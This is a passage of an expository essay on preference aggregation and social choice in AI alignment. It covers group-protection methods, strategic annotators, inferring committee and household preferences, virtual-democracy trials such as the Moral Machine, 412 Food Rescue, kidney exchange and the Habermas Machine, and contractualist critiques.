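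The main objection is that the symmetry assumption excludes the minorities who most need help. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which most users mildly prefer an option that does great harm to the rest. If 70 per cent of users gain 1 from the option and 30 per cent lose 10, the average is −2.3. But with the sharpness they assume, users choose the option 51 per cent of the time, so both the standard fit and the sign estimator rank it first.

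### Protecting groups

Other methods give up the goal of a single score for everyone's average, and try to protect groups within the population. The grant example, in which the information costs 80 per cent of users 1 and gives the other 20 per cent 10, shows how much they differ. Suppose that users always choose what they prefer and that there is no KL penalty:

| Method | Answers that mention the grant | Average gain per user |
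|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, Nash learning or sign estimator | None | 0 |
| Worst-off group, compared with leaving the grant out | None | 0 |
| Worst-off group, compared with each group's best answer | 91% | 1.09 |
| Proportional policy | 20% | 0.24 |
| Best single policy | All | 1.20 |
| A separate policy for each group | Only those to users who want it | 2.00 |

Maximising the reward of the worst-off group can work against low-income students. If the developer measures each group's gain relative to an answer that omits the grant, richer students become the worst-off group whenever the answer mentions it, so the policy never does. If he measures how far each group falls short of its favourite answer, low-income students could lose 10 when an answer omits the grant, and richer students only 1 when one mentions it. The policy then mentions the grant in ten answers out of eleven,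 which makes the two average losses equal. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of anyone's reward, so the developer has to choose between these results.

The method also lets a small loss to one group outweigh a large gain to another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this method as a special case of a more flexible approach, which maximises average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. With a limit of 0.5, the policy could mention the grant half the time, and with a limit of 1 it could always do so. Someone still has to choose the limit and know people's utilities.

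A proportional policy gives each answer a probability that reflects how many people like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that when 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning always give that answer if there is no KL penalty. If two per cent of people switch their preference to the other answer, the policy always gives that one instead.

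Pooled comparisons do not always show what share of people like each answer best. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favourite. Kim and his co-authors therefore work out which shares are consistent with the win rates and choose a policy that suits them. An answer's share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any rival, since everyone who likes it best picks it every time. For the five annotators in the majority example, this limits A to 60 per cent, B to 40 per cent and C to zero. These limits add up to 100 per cent, so they must be the actual shares.

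Unlike the methods discussed earlier, this one needs no record of which group an annotator belongs to. But it considers only first choices, and it reproduces people's mistakes as well as their tastes. If 30 per cent of people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, 30 per cent of answers will repeat that claim. It can also satisfy fewer people than always giving the most popular answer. If 60 per cent of users like A best and 40 per cent like B best, always answering A gives 60 per cent of them their favourite. Drawing A and B in those proportions gives users their favourite only 52 per cent of the time, because many get the answer the other group prefers.

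A developer who knows which group a user belongs to can train a language model to answer each group differently. Fitting a separate reward model for each group is straightforward if the groups don't overlap. But a user may be a student, a parent and a nurse all at once, and with ten such categories there can be over a thousand combinations, most with very little data.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to. It keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group, combines the sets for the user's groups, and updates them after each comparison. Its guaranteed distortion for every group approaches the same *D* that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the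 group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the best fixed mix of coffees would have given that group 8 per cent more utility than the method did, and 28 per cent more than Nash learning did. The choices were simulated, however, and four coffees are a much simpler set of options than everything a chatbot could write.

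The guarantee is better than the one for the whole population only if group membership predicts what people want. A small group also needs about as many comparisons from its own members as a large one, so getting enough from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would take a very large random sample. Serving each user's preferences more closely can also reinforce their mistakes. A user who likes to hear that he is right would get a policy trained to agree with him. Separate policies are impossible when one decision affects everyone, such as where a charity should send a single delivery of food.

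### Annotators who misreport

An annotator who knows that her choices will influence a model may answer strategically instead of honestly. Under Borda's rule, B beats A by 7 points to 6 when everyone answers honestly. If the three annotators who rank A, B, C claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 4, C's rises to 5, and A wins with 6. The reward model then learns that C is better than B, although all five annotators prefer B to C.

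A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when any of three or more options can win and voters can rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two other strategyproof rules for cases where each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The developer can hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which side each person is on, so that exaggerating achieves nothing. The developer can also pick one annotator at random and follow her preferences completely, which gives her no reason to lie but gives the others no influence. They prove that both rules also follow the group's preference when it is unanimous.

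These rules ignore the strength of a preference, so users cannot lie about it. In the grant example, the answers never mention the grant under a majority vote, and the average gain is zero. If the developer follows a random user, the answers mention it 20 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.24. A developer who knew everyone's true utilities could raise the average gain to 1.2 by always mentioning the grant. But if he asked users for their utilities, the richer students could claim to lose 100 instead of 1, and the grant would disappear from the answers.

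Some methods protect only partly against annotators who lie about their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method by Kleine Buening and others that takes a median of reward estimates fitted to the labels and is approximately strategyproof. A median limits the influence of one extreme annotator, but it also limits the influence of a few people with unusual needs. Kim and his co-authors limit how much influence a group can gain by lying. Under their rule, a group can make its favourite answer certain only if it includes the whole population.

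## Using these methods for group decisions

Committees, households and parliaments have to make one decision for everybody, and many of them keep records of what they decided. A developer could learn from such records in three ways:

- Clone the group, by training a model on its past decisions to predict the next one.
- Infer a group reward, by finding one score that explains the decisions as if a single person had made them, and then look for options with a high score.
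- Learn the members, by fitting a separate reward for each person, predicting how each would rank the options in a new case, and applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

Cloning involves the fewest claims about the group. A clone of a planning committee reproduces its habits, and its predictions hold as long as the members, the voting rule and the kind of case stay the same. A group reward could be more useful, because a program could use it to find options the committee never considered, but it is also much easier to misread.

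### A committee of three

Suppose the three members of a committee value a project at +1, +1 and −10, compared with doing nothing. The committee adopts the project two to one under majority rule, but rejects it if the vote must be unanimous. An observer who treats the committee as one person would infer that it likes the project under majority rule and dislikes it under unanimity, even though the members' values are the same in both cases.

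Noise in the votes doesn't remove the problem. If each member follows the Bradley–Terry model with η = 1, the members who gain vote for the project 73 per cent of the time, and the one who loses almost never does. An observer who sees many such decisions would infer these rewards:

| How the committee decides | Chance of adopting | Inferred group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 53% | +0.14 |
| A member drawn at random | 49% | −0.05 |
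| Unanimity | 0.002% | −10.6 |

The members' values add up to −8 in every row. A program that maximised the reward inferred from majority decisions would search for more projects like this one, and each would harm the third member ten times as much as it helped either of the others.

The outcome also depends on whether members can make deals. The third member could offer the others 2 each to vote against the project. They would get 2 instead of 1, and he would lose 4 instead of 10, so the committee would reject the project under the same majority rule.

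### Agendas and reasons

Whoever sets the agenda can influence the record as well. In the cycle from the last section, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If she starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. The committee adopts whichever option she holds back until the end.

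The votes look consistent each time. If the chair favours A, the observer sees that B beat C and A beat B, which fits a reward that ranks A first, B second and C third. If the chair favours C, the votes fit the order C, A, B. In both cases the observer never sees the one vote that would reveal the cycle, and mistakes the chair's preference for the committee's.

A group can also contradict itself when it gives reasons. Suppose a committee funds a project only if it is both feasible and useful, and its members judge one application like this:

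| | Feasible? | Useful? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority finds the project feasible and useful and still refuses to fund it. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In data that record only the majority's findings and decisions, the same two findings lead to funding in one case and refusal in another, so no reward based on those findings can fit both. If the committee voted on the two criteria and let those votes determine the decision, it would fund the project. Past decisions can't show which procedure is better, because that depends on how committees should work.

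### Separating preferences from power

Economists ran into the same problem when studying families. They long treated a household as one consumer with one utility function, which implies that how a household spends money shouldn't depend on which member receives it. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance that mostly went to fathers with a benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's around the time of the change. A model with a single reward function for each household could explain this shift only as a change in families' tastes.

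Collective models of the household, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed from the late 1980s, give each member a utility function. A couple acts as if it maximises

μ*u*₁ + (1 − μ)*u*₂,

where μ is the first partner's bargaining power. To separate power from taste, economists look for something that affects μ but neither person's preferences nor the household's total budget, such as who receives a benefit or what the divorce law says. They also need some goods that only one partner uses. Even then, they can usually work out how the division of spending changes but not its starting level, unless they add further assumptions.

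The committee shows why the extra information is necessary. Suppose it bargains in this way, with a weight of *w* on the third member and the rest shared equally between the other two. It adopts the project if (1 − *w*) − 10*w* is positive, which requires *w* to be less than 1/11. If the project is adopted, an observer who knows what the members want can infer that the third has little power. An observer who knows instead that the members have equal power can infer that their values add up to more than zero, but neither conclusion follows from the decision alone.

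Political scientists have better data, because many parliaments record how each member voted. In the 1980s Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method for estimating the positions of members of the United States Congress from these roll calls. In a simple version, each member has an ideal point *x* on a line, a bill would move policy to *Y*, and rejecting it would leave policy at *N*. If members dislike an outcome in proportion to its squared distance from their ideal point, a random utility model gives

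P(yes) = σ(η(*Y* − *N*)(2*x* − *Y* − *N*)).

A member whose ideal point is halfway between *Y* and *N* is equally likely to vote either way. For example, suppose five members have ideal points at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a bill would move policy from −1.4 to 1. The halfway point is −0.2, so apart from noise the members at 0, 1 and 2 vote yes. The bill passes under majority rule but fails if it needs four votes. The observer can predict both results from the same estimates, but could not do so from a single reward for the parliament.

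An ideal point summarizes a member's votes, which depend on more than the member's own views. Party leaders press members to vote together and decide which bills come to a vote, so the estimates also reflect the party's influence. As in the grant example, a clear "no" gives little idea of how much is at stake for the member.

### Letting models of people vote

Most groups have no records of how their members voted on the decisions they would like to automate, so researchers usually learn the members' preferences by asking them to compare hypothetical cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this approach virtual democracy. It is appealing because people answer a few dozen questions once, and models of their preferences can then predict their votes on thousands of cases.

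The largest trial used the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues analyzed 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors. They described each option by 23 features, such as the number of children and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and used Thurstone's model to fit a vector of weights for each visitor. A car would not have time to run 1.3 million models before deciding, so they averaged the weights into one summary model.

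They then proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Given a single model of this type, any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, selects the option with the highest value. Borda's and Copeland's rules both qualify. But the theorem applies only after the individual models have been averaged, and averaging is itself a way of resolving disagreement. In the committee of three, the project's average value is −2.7, so the summary model rejects it. If the three individual models voted instead, with the amount of noise that Noothigattu and colleagues assume, the project would win 56 per cent of the votes.

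Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same option as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure only the effect of averaging the individual models. They don't show that those models were right, because nobody knows what the visitors would have chosen in the test cases.

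The models of individual visitors may not have been accurate, because the average visitor made 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to be estimated. In a simulation with only ten features, the method picked the right option out of five 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* addresses the shortage of comparisons by fitting one model per country and letting the countries vote. This makes the models more accurate but hides disagreement within each country. It also gives a person in a small country more influence than one in a large country, unless the votes are weighted by population. The study also tests rules that share out a series of decisions among voters, so that a minority that would lose every separate vote gets its way some of the time.

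### Food and kidneys

A smaller trial, involving the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue, asked people about decisions they knew at first hand. The charity collects surplus food from shops, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, more than 100 times on a busy day, and often chose whichever was convenient. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

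For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an alternative with 23 people drawn from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Fifteen of them completed every individual session. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, when they last received a donation and other features. Participants could also write an explicit scoring rule. Thirteen answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. The participants then saw how their learned model and their written rule behaved, and picked the one that represented them better.

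For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and Borda's rule combines the rankings. The program shows the top recommendations to a staff member, with an explanation that includes the average rank each type of participant gave them. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the learned models predicted participants' comparisons with about 90 per cent accuracy. When tested on records of past donations, the combined system distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without longer journeys. The participants considered the system fair, though they had volunteered for the project and helped to build it.

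In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such patient, and an algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's judgements to choose among them. They asked 100 online participants which facts about patients ought to count, and took the three most popular answers: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 participants compared all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. They chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6 per cent.

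Freedman and her co-authors fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the participants' answers, which gave a single pooled reward rather than a vote among individual models. In 20 simulations of five years each, the exchange matched about 62 per cent of patients with or without the model's scores. With the scores, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected patients with hard-to-match blood types, who compete for few matches.

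The top type's score was more than four times the next one's when expressed as odds. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such numbers to measure benefit, since preferring one patient 90 per cent of the time doesn't make saving that patient nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues share the concern and never let the scores outweigh the number of transplants. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results barely changed.

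A single set of scores always favours the same types of patient, however many participants disagreed. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman estimated how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across participants. Each time a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the program drew a new set of weights from this distribution and used it to rank possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Matches ranked higher on average than with fixed scores, and the number of transplants did not fall. But the test favoured the new method, because it ranked matches by the same randomly drawn weights that the program used to choose them. A patient's chances would also depend partly on which weights the program happened to draw.

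### Drafting statements a group can accept

In these trials the options existed before anybody voted, but a language model can also write them, and predicted preferences can help decide which to show people. Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in 2022, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A model with 70 billion parameters drafted statements meant to express common ground, and a reward model predicted from each participant's opinion how much that person would agree with each draft. The program then ranked the drafts by a measure of group welfare that could weight everyone equally or give more weight to the least satisfied.

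Participants preferred the resulting statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of a language model that had only received instructions, and more than 65 per cent of the time over the best opinion written by a person. In one test, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions when drafting. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements depended on what individuals had said and were not just agreeable platitudes.

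The successor is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that public decisions get their legitimacy from open discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It predicts how each member of a small group would rank the drafts, then uses those rankings in a simulated election to choose one. The group reads the winning draft and writes criticisms, which the model uses to revise it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. An online citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the country produced similar results.

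The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. The group members also never talked to one another. Agreeing on a statement about taxes is easier than agreeing on a tax rate, because a statement can leave out whatever the group can't settle.

Community Notes, on the social network X, is already in everyday use. Users propose notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, sets out the model that decides which notes to display. In simplified form,

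rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's slant) + noise.

Like the roll-call models, this one learns people's positions from their votes. It then removes the effect of those positions and displays a note only if its remaining quality is high enough. Suppose 70 per cent of raters have a position of +1 and the rest −1. A partisan note with a quality of 0.1 and a slant of 0.8 averages 0.42 above the baseline, while a neutral note with a quality of 0.35 averages 0.35. A simple average ranks the partisan note higher, but a quality threshold of 0.3 admits only the neutral one. Because the method favours notes that both camps agree on, it can also hold back a true note that one camp dislikes.

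In 2025 Meta began testing a similar programme in the United States, based on X's published algorithm. X started a trial that year that lets AI systems write notes while people continue to rate them. Other researchers train the decision rule itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes neural networks that learn how to run an auction. Their training includes a penalty based on the most that any bidder could gain by lying. The most profitable lie is hard to find, and if the search stops too soon, the rule seems more resistant to lying than it is. The review lists checking learned rules among its open problems.

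### Objections to predicted votes

A correct prediction that someone would vote for a proposal does not mean that she has agreed to it. Researchers built the Moral Machine to study how people judge such dilemmas, and the idea of automating decisions with the answers came later, so its visitors never authorised a model to vote for them. People accept many decisions they didn't vote on because they elected the person who made them, and a defender of automated voting could cite this as a precedent, but voters can question a representative and remove her. The participants in Pittsburgh had closer to this level of control, since they chose their own models, could retrain them, and knew that a member of staff made the final decision. The Habermas Machine uses predictions only to select a draft, and the members say for themselves whether they accept it.

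Preferences also change when people discuss a question. Some Pittsburgh participants revised their models after writing down their rules, and many people who used the Habermas Machine changed their views. A model fitted beforehand would have voted according to views that the person later gave up. Developers can ask people again from time to time, but this helps only with questions that somebody has reopened. If models decide every case, people have less reason to discuss those cases.

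Some of the people most affected by a decision may have no model trained on their choices. In Pittsburgh, staff at the recipient organisations spoke for the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who also knew little about how the deliveries worked. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely. In the kidney study, people recruited online judged patients they would never meet. Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and doctors, and they do not recommend using the scores from their study.

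Errors that differ between groups can change the result of a vote. Suppose 55 of 100 members want A and 45 want B. The models predict the votes of A's supporters correctly 75 per cent of the time and those of B's supporters 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because A's supporters answered fewer questions. The overall accuracy is 84 per cent, but the expected number of predicted votes for A is 55 × 0.75 + 45 × 0.05, or 43.5, so B wins. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel out across voters, but in this example a larger electorate makes the wrong result more likely.

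They also report that a later study predicted Moral Machine answers better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This lets the model fill gaps in one person's answers with what is typical of others. It should work well for typical people, but someone with unusual views who answered few questions would get a model whose votes largely match the majority's. Developers can check for this problem by measuring accuracy separately for each group, then ask more questions where it is low.

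### Agreed norms or aggregated preferences

Better predictions would not answer critics who think that adding up preferences is the wrong aim. The best-known argument for it is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose every member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group's preferences do too, and the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. If the members also agree about how likely each outcome is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

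*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because an impartial person would choose as if she had the same chance of being each member. On the three-member committee, such a person would expect to lose 2.7 from the project, so she would reject it. Equal weighting takes account of how much the third member stands to lose, which majority rule ignores, and it doesn't let one person block a project over a trivial loss, as a unanimity rule would.

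Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the premise about unanimous preferences can conflict with personal freedom. *Aggregation* retells his example of a prudish man, a lewd man and a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether to read it himself, the lewd man reads it and the prude does not, yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead. A system that learned their preferences and followed them whenever the two men agreed would give the book to the prude, even though he doesn't want to read it.

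Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preference aggregation as the goal of AI alignment. They point out that the preferences a developer collects may not be the kind Harsanyi's argument concerns. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Their answers are evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories when the writers' claims also count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people's utilities are comparable. Nothing in utility theory shows that a loss of 10 on one person's scale is ten times as important as a gain of 1 on another's, so anyone who makes that comparison has to defend it on moral grounds.

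They propose that the people affected by a system negotiate the norms it should follow, which would depend on its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot would follow a standard for good assistants. Copyright holders might be able to veto the copying of their work. The authors call this approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that judges rules by whether people could reasonably reject them. They think it is also more practical, because companies and governments with conflicting interests might accept shared limits but would be unlikely to build a machine that weighs everyone's interests equally.

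People may not agree on norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own. When the effects are serious, they expect people to agree more easily on minimum standards than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. They also suggest that systems could follow norms people would agree to if they negotiated. But somebody has to predict those norms, and a predicted agreement, like a predicted vote, is not consent. Real negotiations avoid this problem, but their results depend on bargaining power, as they do in a household.

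Norms can also leave the hardest part of a decision open. Even if everyone in Pittsburgh accepts that food should go where people need it most, without excessive driving, the dispatcher still has to decide whether a poorer neighbourhood justifies another 20 minutes on the road. Lee and colleagues observe that people who fully share a principle tend to disagree about such thresholds and trade-offs, which an algorithm has to specify. Aggregation gives an answer in these cases, whereas further negotiation may not.

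The trials already combine the two approaches. Noothigattu and colleagues would consult their model only when a car could not avoid an accident and the law did not settle what to do. In the kidney study, maximizing the number of transplants always came first, and preferences only broke ties. Participants also helped decide which facts could count, and most did not accept race as a reason for priority. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, had more support as a criterion, with 53 answers in favour and five against. A contractualist would still want to know whether a patient who used to drink heavily could reasonably reject that criterion, which these counts don't settle.
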